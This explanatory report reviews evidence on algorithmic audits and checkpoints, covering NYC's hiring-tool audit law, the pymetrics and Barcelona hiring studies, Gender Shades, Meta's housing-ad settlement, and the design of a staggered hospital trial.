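The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement system ineffective. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

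The 17 are possible violations, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published something, so the review couldn't cover employers that ignored the law entirely.

The department relied mainly on complaints, which seldom reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to do so.

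The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the city's technology office and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because the department has chosen not to look for such evidence.

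There have been signs of a tougher approach since then. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought methods from the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff and another study could help, but neither corrects a faulty audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and the later announcements don't show that employers have since been penalized or improved their audits.

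### How pooling hides a gap

Even an honest audit with complete data can mislead if it combines different jobs. Suppose a company uses one tool for two roles:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Role 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both roles pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The ratio of selection rates in each role is far below the four-fifths threshold, but the pooled ratio shows perfect parity. A woman rejected for an engineering job gains nothing when the tool selects women at a higher rate than men for another role.

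Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any role. Suppose one role selects 60% of applicants from both groups and another selects 20% from both. If 80 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B apply for the first role, and the rest apply for the second, the tool selects 52% of group A and 28% of group B overall. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each role is 1.0. An auditor therefore has to calculate the ratio for each role before interpreting the pooled figure.

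### The Stanford study of one vendor's tools

Researchers from Stanford and two other universities have presented evidence that pooling hides gaps like these in practice. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from other people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

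Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. An earlier study by pymetrics staff had also pooled the data and found no problem.

The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as harming a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions at once. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met this definition. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the tools had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most favoured group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3%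 of positions met the definition.

The data end before Local Law 144 took effect, so these tools had not passed audits under it. But the city's example of how to calculate the ratio appears to merge data from different employers and positions. An auditor who followed it would have reported ratios above 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't tell whether the tools chose well, or whether a fairer tool would have worked equally well for the employers. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect they undercounted the harm, but people who don't report their race may differ from those who do, so the missing data could bias the ratios in either direction. Results for games may also not apply to tools that read CVs.

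The study also found a problem that impact ratios don't measure. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the tools rejected 4% from all ten, more than the researchers would have expected if each decision were independent. To see whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a sample of applicants. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. An auditor with records alone couldn't have found this, because records don't show how someone would have done in a job they never applied for.

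### An audit of the whole hiring process

The Stanford researchers knew a lot about the vendor's scores but little about what employers did with them. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, has the opposite strength. Its author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas, examined Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. She had about 497,000 records of people considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022, but the vendor of the search software, TalentClue, did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, and the agency didn't know either.

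She traced the process through seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency gives it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. TalentClue searches the candidate database.
5. The software returns a list of profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

The agency kept no record of the search terms or the reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. The software also let analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did.

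At the end of the process, men and women appeared to do about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists show larger differences:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
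| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

The software and analysts also matched women to jobs with lower minimum salaries than men, by €1,147 on average. A gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's choice of sector can't fully explain it. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

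The samples are large, so chance probably doesn't explain the gaps in the table. But the data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit can't separate unequal treatment from differences in qualifications. It also can't show whether the software or the analysts caused the gaps. The figures by country of origin are less reliable. The paper reports that the agency sent employers the names of 0.077% of non-EU candidates, but it lists only 242 such candidates, and one person in 242 would be 0.4%.

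*Applied and Filtered* goes too far in arguing that an audit like New York's would have found this system non-discriminatory. Such an audit gives no verdict, and it would also have compared racial and ethnic groups. But an audit that compared men and women only at the hiring stage would have missed every gap in the table. The paper recommends recording search terms, requiring vendors to supply information and monitoring results continuously. It doesn't report whether the agency made any changes.

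### Who pays and who chooses

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the prospect of repeat business doesn't count as one. These audits are still more independent than the self-assessment that the EU will accept for hiring tools.

Groves and colleagues found that people in this market described four kinds of work as part of auditing: preparing a client's data, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had done the audit properly. Several firms sold more than one of these services, and two interviewees said that advice was more lucrative than audits. In some early audits, the auditors worked in another department of the organization they were auditing. In financial auditing, by contrast, the US Sarbanes-Oxley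 Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Several auditors thought working closely with a client made their audits better. One couldn't do a good audit until clients improved their record-keeping. This is a reasonable argument for having someone help with the data, but that person doesn't have to judge the result.

An employer that can choose its auditor can also shop around for a favorable result. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.78, and three auditors each test a different sample of applicants. If their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the three will be about 0.805 on average. The employer can publish that estimate without any auditor having been dishonest. Gerchick and colleagues looked at one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards and found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.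 The auditor may be lenient, or its clients may have kept the failures private.

Outside funding doesn't free an audit from every influence. An EU research project paid for the Barcelona audit, and its funding conditions limited the work to bias and fairness, excluding reliability and privacy. The Stanford researchers depended on pymetrics for their data, under an agreement that protected company secrets but gave the vendor no right to edit or block the results. The researchers worry that findings like theirs will discourage other vendors from volunteering for audits, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

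A regulator could reduce these conflicts by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them a fixed fee from a fund employers pay into. Each auditor would send the full report straight to the regulator, so an employer couldn't withhold it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits and a rule that employers register an audit before using a tool. These changes would also solve much of the problem of missing reports if employers had to register every hiring tool, rather than deciding for themselves which ones count.

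The benefit agency doesn't have to wait for such a law. It can ask a public audit office to choose the auditor, and use the software contract to require the vendor to supply the data and allow tests. Before the first audit begins, the auditor's contract should guarantee the right to publish and set the date and fee for a return visit.

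## Whether checkpoints change outcomes

An auditor who returns after a year can see whether an organisation corrected its classifier, but not necessarily whether anyone is better off. A study of a checkpoint can report four different results:

1. Someone did the check.
2. The check found a fault.
3. The organisation changed the system.
4. People were better off.

A checkpoint can reveal a problem without leading anyone to act on it, and action can fail to improve outcomes. An employer in New York can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a failed pilot, but caseworkers with biases of their own took over. The maker of the health-care algorithm reduced its bias in tests on stored data, but those tests didn't change any patient's care.

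A study also needs a comparison. If the benefit agency halves its wrong flags after an audit, the cause might be a clearer form or a change in who applies. Choosing at random which teams do the check makes the two groups alike on average in every other way. Researchers who can't do this usually compare results before and after the check, or compare organisations that did the check with others that didn't. With either method, something other than the check could explain the difference.

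### Evaluations of the tools

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools, including software for testing fairness, templates for documenting data and guides for running workshops. The reviewers looked for evidence that using a tool caused the result its designers wanted.

Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two studied it. Both studies were about workshop guides, one used in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third publication asserted that its tool was effective, and the fourth pointed out that user tests capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

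Most of the evaluations tested usability, or how easily people can use a tool. The review gives no exact count, but it names seven publications that explicitly took a usability or user-centred approach, and it found the same focus implicit in others. In a typical test, an engineer works alone with the tool on a public dataset such as COMPAS. This can show that engineers misread a chart, but not whether their manager would give them time to use the tool or whether their team would act on what they found. A usability study therefore doesn't establish even the first result on the scale, because it doesn't show that people do the check at work.

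Making a tool easier to use can also work against its purpose, because many of these tools are meant to interrupt engineers' habits and make them think. One publication in the review compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saves time but may leave users with a poorer understanding.

The figure of two in 37 isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 that qualified, searched only until December 2022 and used only public documents. Companies may have better evidence in their own files, but an agency choosing a tool can't see it.

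### An experiment with datasheets

A datasheet is a standard document that describes who collected a dataset, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice problems. The 23 participants had to plan a system to detect faces in a jewellery chain's shops and recognise repeat thieves. They received 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet too, then asked everyone to think aloud for about 25 minutes.

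Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven first did so while reading the datasheet. Boyd then interviewed everyone, asking increasingly direct questions. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had mentioned a problem, as had 10 of the 11 with one. The other engineer had never read the datasheet. The datasheet therefore seems to have affected when engineers thought of a problem more than whether they could think of one.

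The gap of 30 percentage points is large, but the groups are small. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up in either group, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

Noticing a problem also doesn't settle what to do about it. One engineer read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task. Another thought it would be worse to miss a thief than to flag innocent shoppers. A third wanted to know how badly a wrong match could hurt someone before deciding whether to use a model at all. The experiment is evidence that a check can help engineers find faults, but not that they then fix them, because nobody built a system.

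### An experiment with programmers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) evaluated models built by about 400 programmers, most of them on a machine-learning course. The programmers had to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information in a job application. They applied their models to 20,000 people whose real scores came from an international survey of adult skills.

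The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups. One received a representative sample as training data. The other three received a skewed sample like one a company might already have. One of these three groups got no help, one got a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy. To test for bias, they had the models score pairs of people who were identical except for their gender.

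Representative data helped most. About a third of its benefit came from extra effort, because programmers who had it worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards. A bonus for fairness will therefore probably achieve less if the organisation supplies poor data.

The reminder made models more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors. Suppose a model underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20. Its mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder reduces the standard deviation to 15, the mean squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325, but the model still underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had fixed the bias.

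Programmers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias. But most people who received it didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of programmers who got only the reminder. Understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so the programmers who understood the guidance may have been better to begin with. A manager deciding whether to hand out guidance should look at the average result for everyone who received it.

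Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the programmers were Black or Latino, so the evidence about those two groups is weak. However, men tended to make the same errors as other men, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) named prediction accuracy as the main outcome in *Biased Programmers?*, their entry in a public trial registry, but they did so 17 days after the trial's listed start. The experiment shows that better data changes a system when programmers work for grades or prizes. No employer used the models, so the experiment can't show whether any applicant would have been better off.

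### Naming companies in public

In May 2017, an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies their results in December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

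All three named companies had released new versions, IBM in 66 days and the others in about 190. The table shows the error rates and the gap between the groups with the most and fewest errors, out of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
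|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The companies narrowed the gap by reducing their error rates on darker-skinned women, which fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. No company's error rate on lighter-skinned men rose.

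The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody tested them in 2017. Amazon's gap could have been 50 points then and fallen by almost 19 without any public naming, or it could have been 31 points and not changed. The named companies improved, and the timing makes it likely that the audit contributed, but the results can't show how much they would have improved anyway.

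The new versions may also have improved more on this test than in general use. The auditors hadn't shared their photographs, but they had published enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set. The test also left out faces the software failed to detect, so a product could score better by giving no answer on difficult faces. In its own test, IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, and found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The outside test found 17%.

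None of this measured what happened to people. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and a later NIST test of 189 algorithms still found large racial gaps in false matches when software checked whether two photographs showed the same person. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling such software to the police, at least for a time. These decisions may have affected the public more than better accuracy did. But they followed mass protests against racism, so they can't be attributed to the audit alone.

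### Meta's court-supervised change

In June 2022, Meta settled a US case about discrimination in how it delivered housing ads. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also had to build a system to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience that is eligible to see it. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta had agreed to specific targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

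The targets use a measure called variance. To calculate it, Meta compares each group's share of the times an ad appeared with that group's share of all the ads that eligible people saw in the previous 30 days, then adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. If men and women each account for 50% of all the ads seen, but men account for 40% of one ad's appearances and women for 60%, that ad's variance is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 10%. Among housing ads that appear at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race. When an ad's variance is too high, Meta's software raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users.

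Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta proposed and the government accepted, verifies Meta's compliance reports by recalculating the figures from totals that Meta supplies. It doesn't run test ads or receive information about costs, so it can't tell whether the change helped or harmed people looking for a home.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) placed 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which they inferred would turn on Meta's system. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, such as golf, insurance and a hair product. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day.

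In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But Imana and colleagues couldn't see the official shares, so they estimated them from the average of the ads with the system on, which meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. The experiment shows that the system made delivery more consistent across ads, but it's weaker evidence that delivery matched the right audience, and it doesn't verify Meta's official results for real housing ads.

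The drawbacks were clearer. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Budgets were fixed, so the two figures largely measure the same change. The researchers made six comparisons between groups for the hair-product ad, which normally reached more Black people and more women. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, although the worse-served group lost exposure too.

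### Counting impressions instead of people

Meta's measure counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, so showing an ad again to the same person counts as much as showing it to someone new. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. If the target is an even split, the measured variance is zero.

A less extreme change could pass for progress. Suppose an ad has 1,000 impressions and should be split evenly between men and women:

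| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men who saw the ad | 600 | 400 |
| Impressions for men | 600 | 500 |
| Women who saw the ad | 400 | 350 |
| Impressions for women | 400 | 500 |
| Variance | 10% | 0% |

The ad now scores perfectly, but 200 fewer men and 50 fewer women have seen it. Counting people would expose the repetition, since women would be only 47% of those reached. But it wouldn't prevent levelling down, because an ad that reached 300 men and 300 women would also score perfectly. A better rule would count people and require that the number reached in each group doesn't fall.

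The settlement's targets have another gap, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, for which spending and audience figures are public, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions unchanged, though the researchers found no evidence that it does this.

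The higher cost was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four equal budgets for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For every group they studied, this reached more people than Meta's system in the great majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal results, since some groups cost more to reach.

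Meta has voluntarily extended its system to ads for jobs and credit. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black people. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% with no label. The researchers tested only one ad on three audiences, but the difference suggests that the court's targets for housing ads had more effect than Meta's voluntary extension.

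The ads in each pair had to go to different people so that they wouldn't compete with each other, and rival advertisers may therefore account for some of the differences. Still, this study comes closer than the others to measuring whether people benefit, and it found mostly a loss. Seeing an ad is only a first step toward finding a home, and nobody in the experiment was looking for one through these ads.

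### Hospital surveys and device recalls

Researchers can survey hospitals about whether they test their models on their own patients for accuracy and bias. A "yes" is evidence that someone did the check, but it doesn't show how many patients from each group the test included, whether anyone had set a limit for acceptable performance, or what the hospital did when a model failed. Hospitals may also count a vendor's report as a local test unless the survey defines that term.

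Researchers could link the answers to patients' outcomes, but hospitals that test their models probably differ in other ways. Suppose that 50 hospitals test and 50 don't. Well-staffed hospitals miss 35 serious cases per 1,000 and poorly staffed ones miss 65, whether or not they test. If 40 of the hospitals that test are well staffed, but only 10 of the others are, the averages will be:

- with testing: (40 × 35 + 10 × 65) / 50 = 41 misses per 1,000;
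- without testing: (10 × 35 + 40 × 65) / 50 = 59 misses per 1,000.

In this example, testing appears to prevent 18 misses per 1,000 patients but actually prevents none. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here staffing, influences both the check and the outcome. Comparing hospitals with similar staffing would remove this source of confounding, but not unrecorded ones, such as how readily managers listen to bad news.

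Recalls of medical devices raise the same problem. If companies more often recall devices that never had a clinical study, the missing study may be why a fault reached patients. But a company in a hurry may skip the study and do less engineering work, and the poor engineering could cause the recall. A fair comparison would match devices by type, risk and time on the market.

A heavily used device is also more likely to be recalled than a rarely used one, even if it is no worse. If a fault affects one scan in 10,000, a device that reads 200,000 scans will show it about 20 times, while one that reads 2,000 will probably never show it. A recall may also mean that monitoring worked, since someone found a fault and the company had to act. A country with no recalls could therefore have excellent devices or nobody looking for faults.

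### Fairness, robustness and safety together

A checkpoint for all three aims needs a study that measures all three, before and after. None of the four studies in this table did so:

| Study | Compared with | Furthest result measured | Fairness | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Engineers without a datasheet | A fault found | Whether engineers raised it | No | No |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Programmers with different data or help | A changed model | Effect of changing gender | Skewed training data, representative test data | No |
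| Raji and Buolamwini | The same companies a year earlier, and two others | A changed product | Errors by sex and skin type | No | No |
| Imana and colleagues | The same ads without Meta's system | People reached | Audience by sex and race | No | No |

Cowgill and colleagues came closest because their models had to work on a population that differed from the training data, which tests robustness to distribution shift. But they didn't test deliberate attacks or weight errors by harm. In the other studies, nobody would have noticed if the companies had made their systems fairer but easier to fool, as happened in some of the training experiments described earlier.

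### A trial that hospitals could run

Hospitals could test a checkpoint in a staggered trial, in which they all eventually introduce it, but in random order. Suppose 24 hospitals already use a model that warns staff when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. For the first quarter, they all continue as usual. Each quarter after that, four more randomly chosen hospitals introduce the checkpoint, so all 24 have it by the seventh quarter.

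The researchers would compare each hospital's results before and after it starts using the checkpoint, and would also compare them with results from the same quarter at hospitals that haven't started. Without the second comparison, a mild flu season could make the checkpoint look effective.

All the hospitals should use the same checkpoint. Each quarter, they test the model on their own patients, report the results for each group and compare them with limits set before the trial. A named doctor from outside the project can change the threshold, require a repair or switch off the model. The researchers then measure all four results:

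| Result | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The check was done | Share of tests completed on time, with results for every group |
| It found a fault | Limits that the model missed, confirmed by an independent team |
| The system changed | New thresholds, repairs and shutdowns, and the days each took |
| Patients were better off | Share of dangerously ill patients who got treatment late, in each group |

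The late-treatment rates measure fairness and part of safety. To measure the rest of safety, the researchers count deaths and the false alarms that take nurses away from other patients. To measure robustness, an independent team runs each hospital's current model every quarter on a fixed set of old records, altered with changes such as a missing blood test or a wrong unit. The team counts how many warnings are still correct for each group.

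Suppose staff now treat 30% of dangerously ill patients late, and the hospitals want to detect a fall to 25%. If researchers could assign individual patients at random, an 80% chance of detecting it would require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

patients on each side. But the checkpoint changes the model for a whole hospital. Patients there share staff and equipment, so their results tend to be alike and each extra patient adds less information.

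If differences between hospitals account for 2% of the variation in results, and each hospital has 50 dangerously ill patients a quarter, the trial will include 8,400 patients and have about an 86% chance of detecting the improvement. A simpler trial, in which 12 hospitals have the checkpoint throughout and 12 never do, would have only about a 44% chance with the same number of patients, because it doesn't compare hospitals with their own past. The 86% figure depends on the differences between hospitals staying steady over the 21 months. They may not, so it would be wise to recruit a few more hospitals.

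Detecting effects on fairness requires a larger trial. If 10 of the 50 patients belong to a minority group, a trial with 24 hospitals has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that group's late-treatment rate only if the fall is about 9 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about 84 hospitals. Effects on deaths are even harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients in each arm, even if researchers could assign patients individually. The trial should therefore use late treatment as its main outcome and monitor deaths for signs of serious harm.

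Researchers have to collect the same data in every hospital from the first day. Otherwise, hospitals will seem to develop more faults after they introduce the checkpoint, because only then will someone have started looking for them. The staff who judge whether treatment was late shouldn't know whether the hospital has introduced the checkpoint yet. They should also judge from the patient's condition and not from the model's warning, or they will overlook late treatment of patients the model missed.

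Shared software can also make the trial underestimate the checkpoint's effect. If one hospital finds a fault and the vendor repairs it for every customer, hospitals that haven't started using the checkpoint will benefit too. Delaying the repair at those hospitals would avoid this bias but put patients at risk. The researchers can instead reduce the bias by having hospitals that share a vendor start in the same quarter, though the trial would then need more hospitals.

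Any hospitals that switch off their model during the trial should stay in the analysis, because excluding them would remove the worst models from the results and make the checkpoint look better or worse than it was. Their patients' later treatment also shows whether staff did better without the model.
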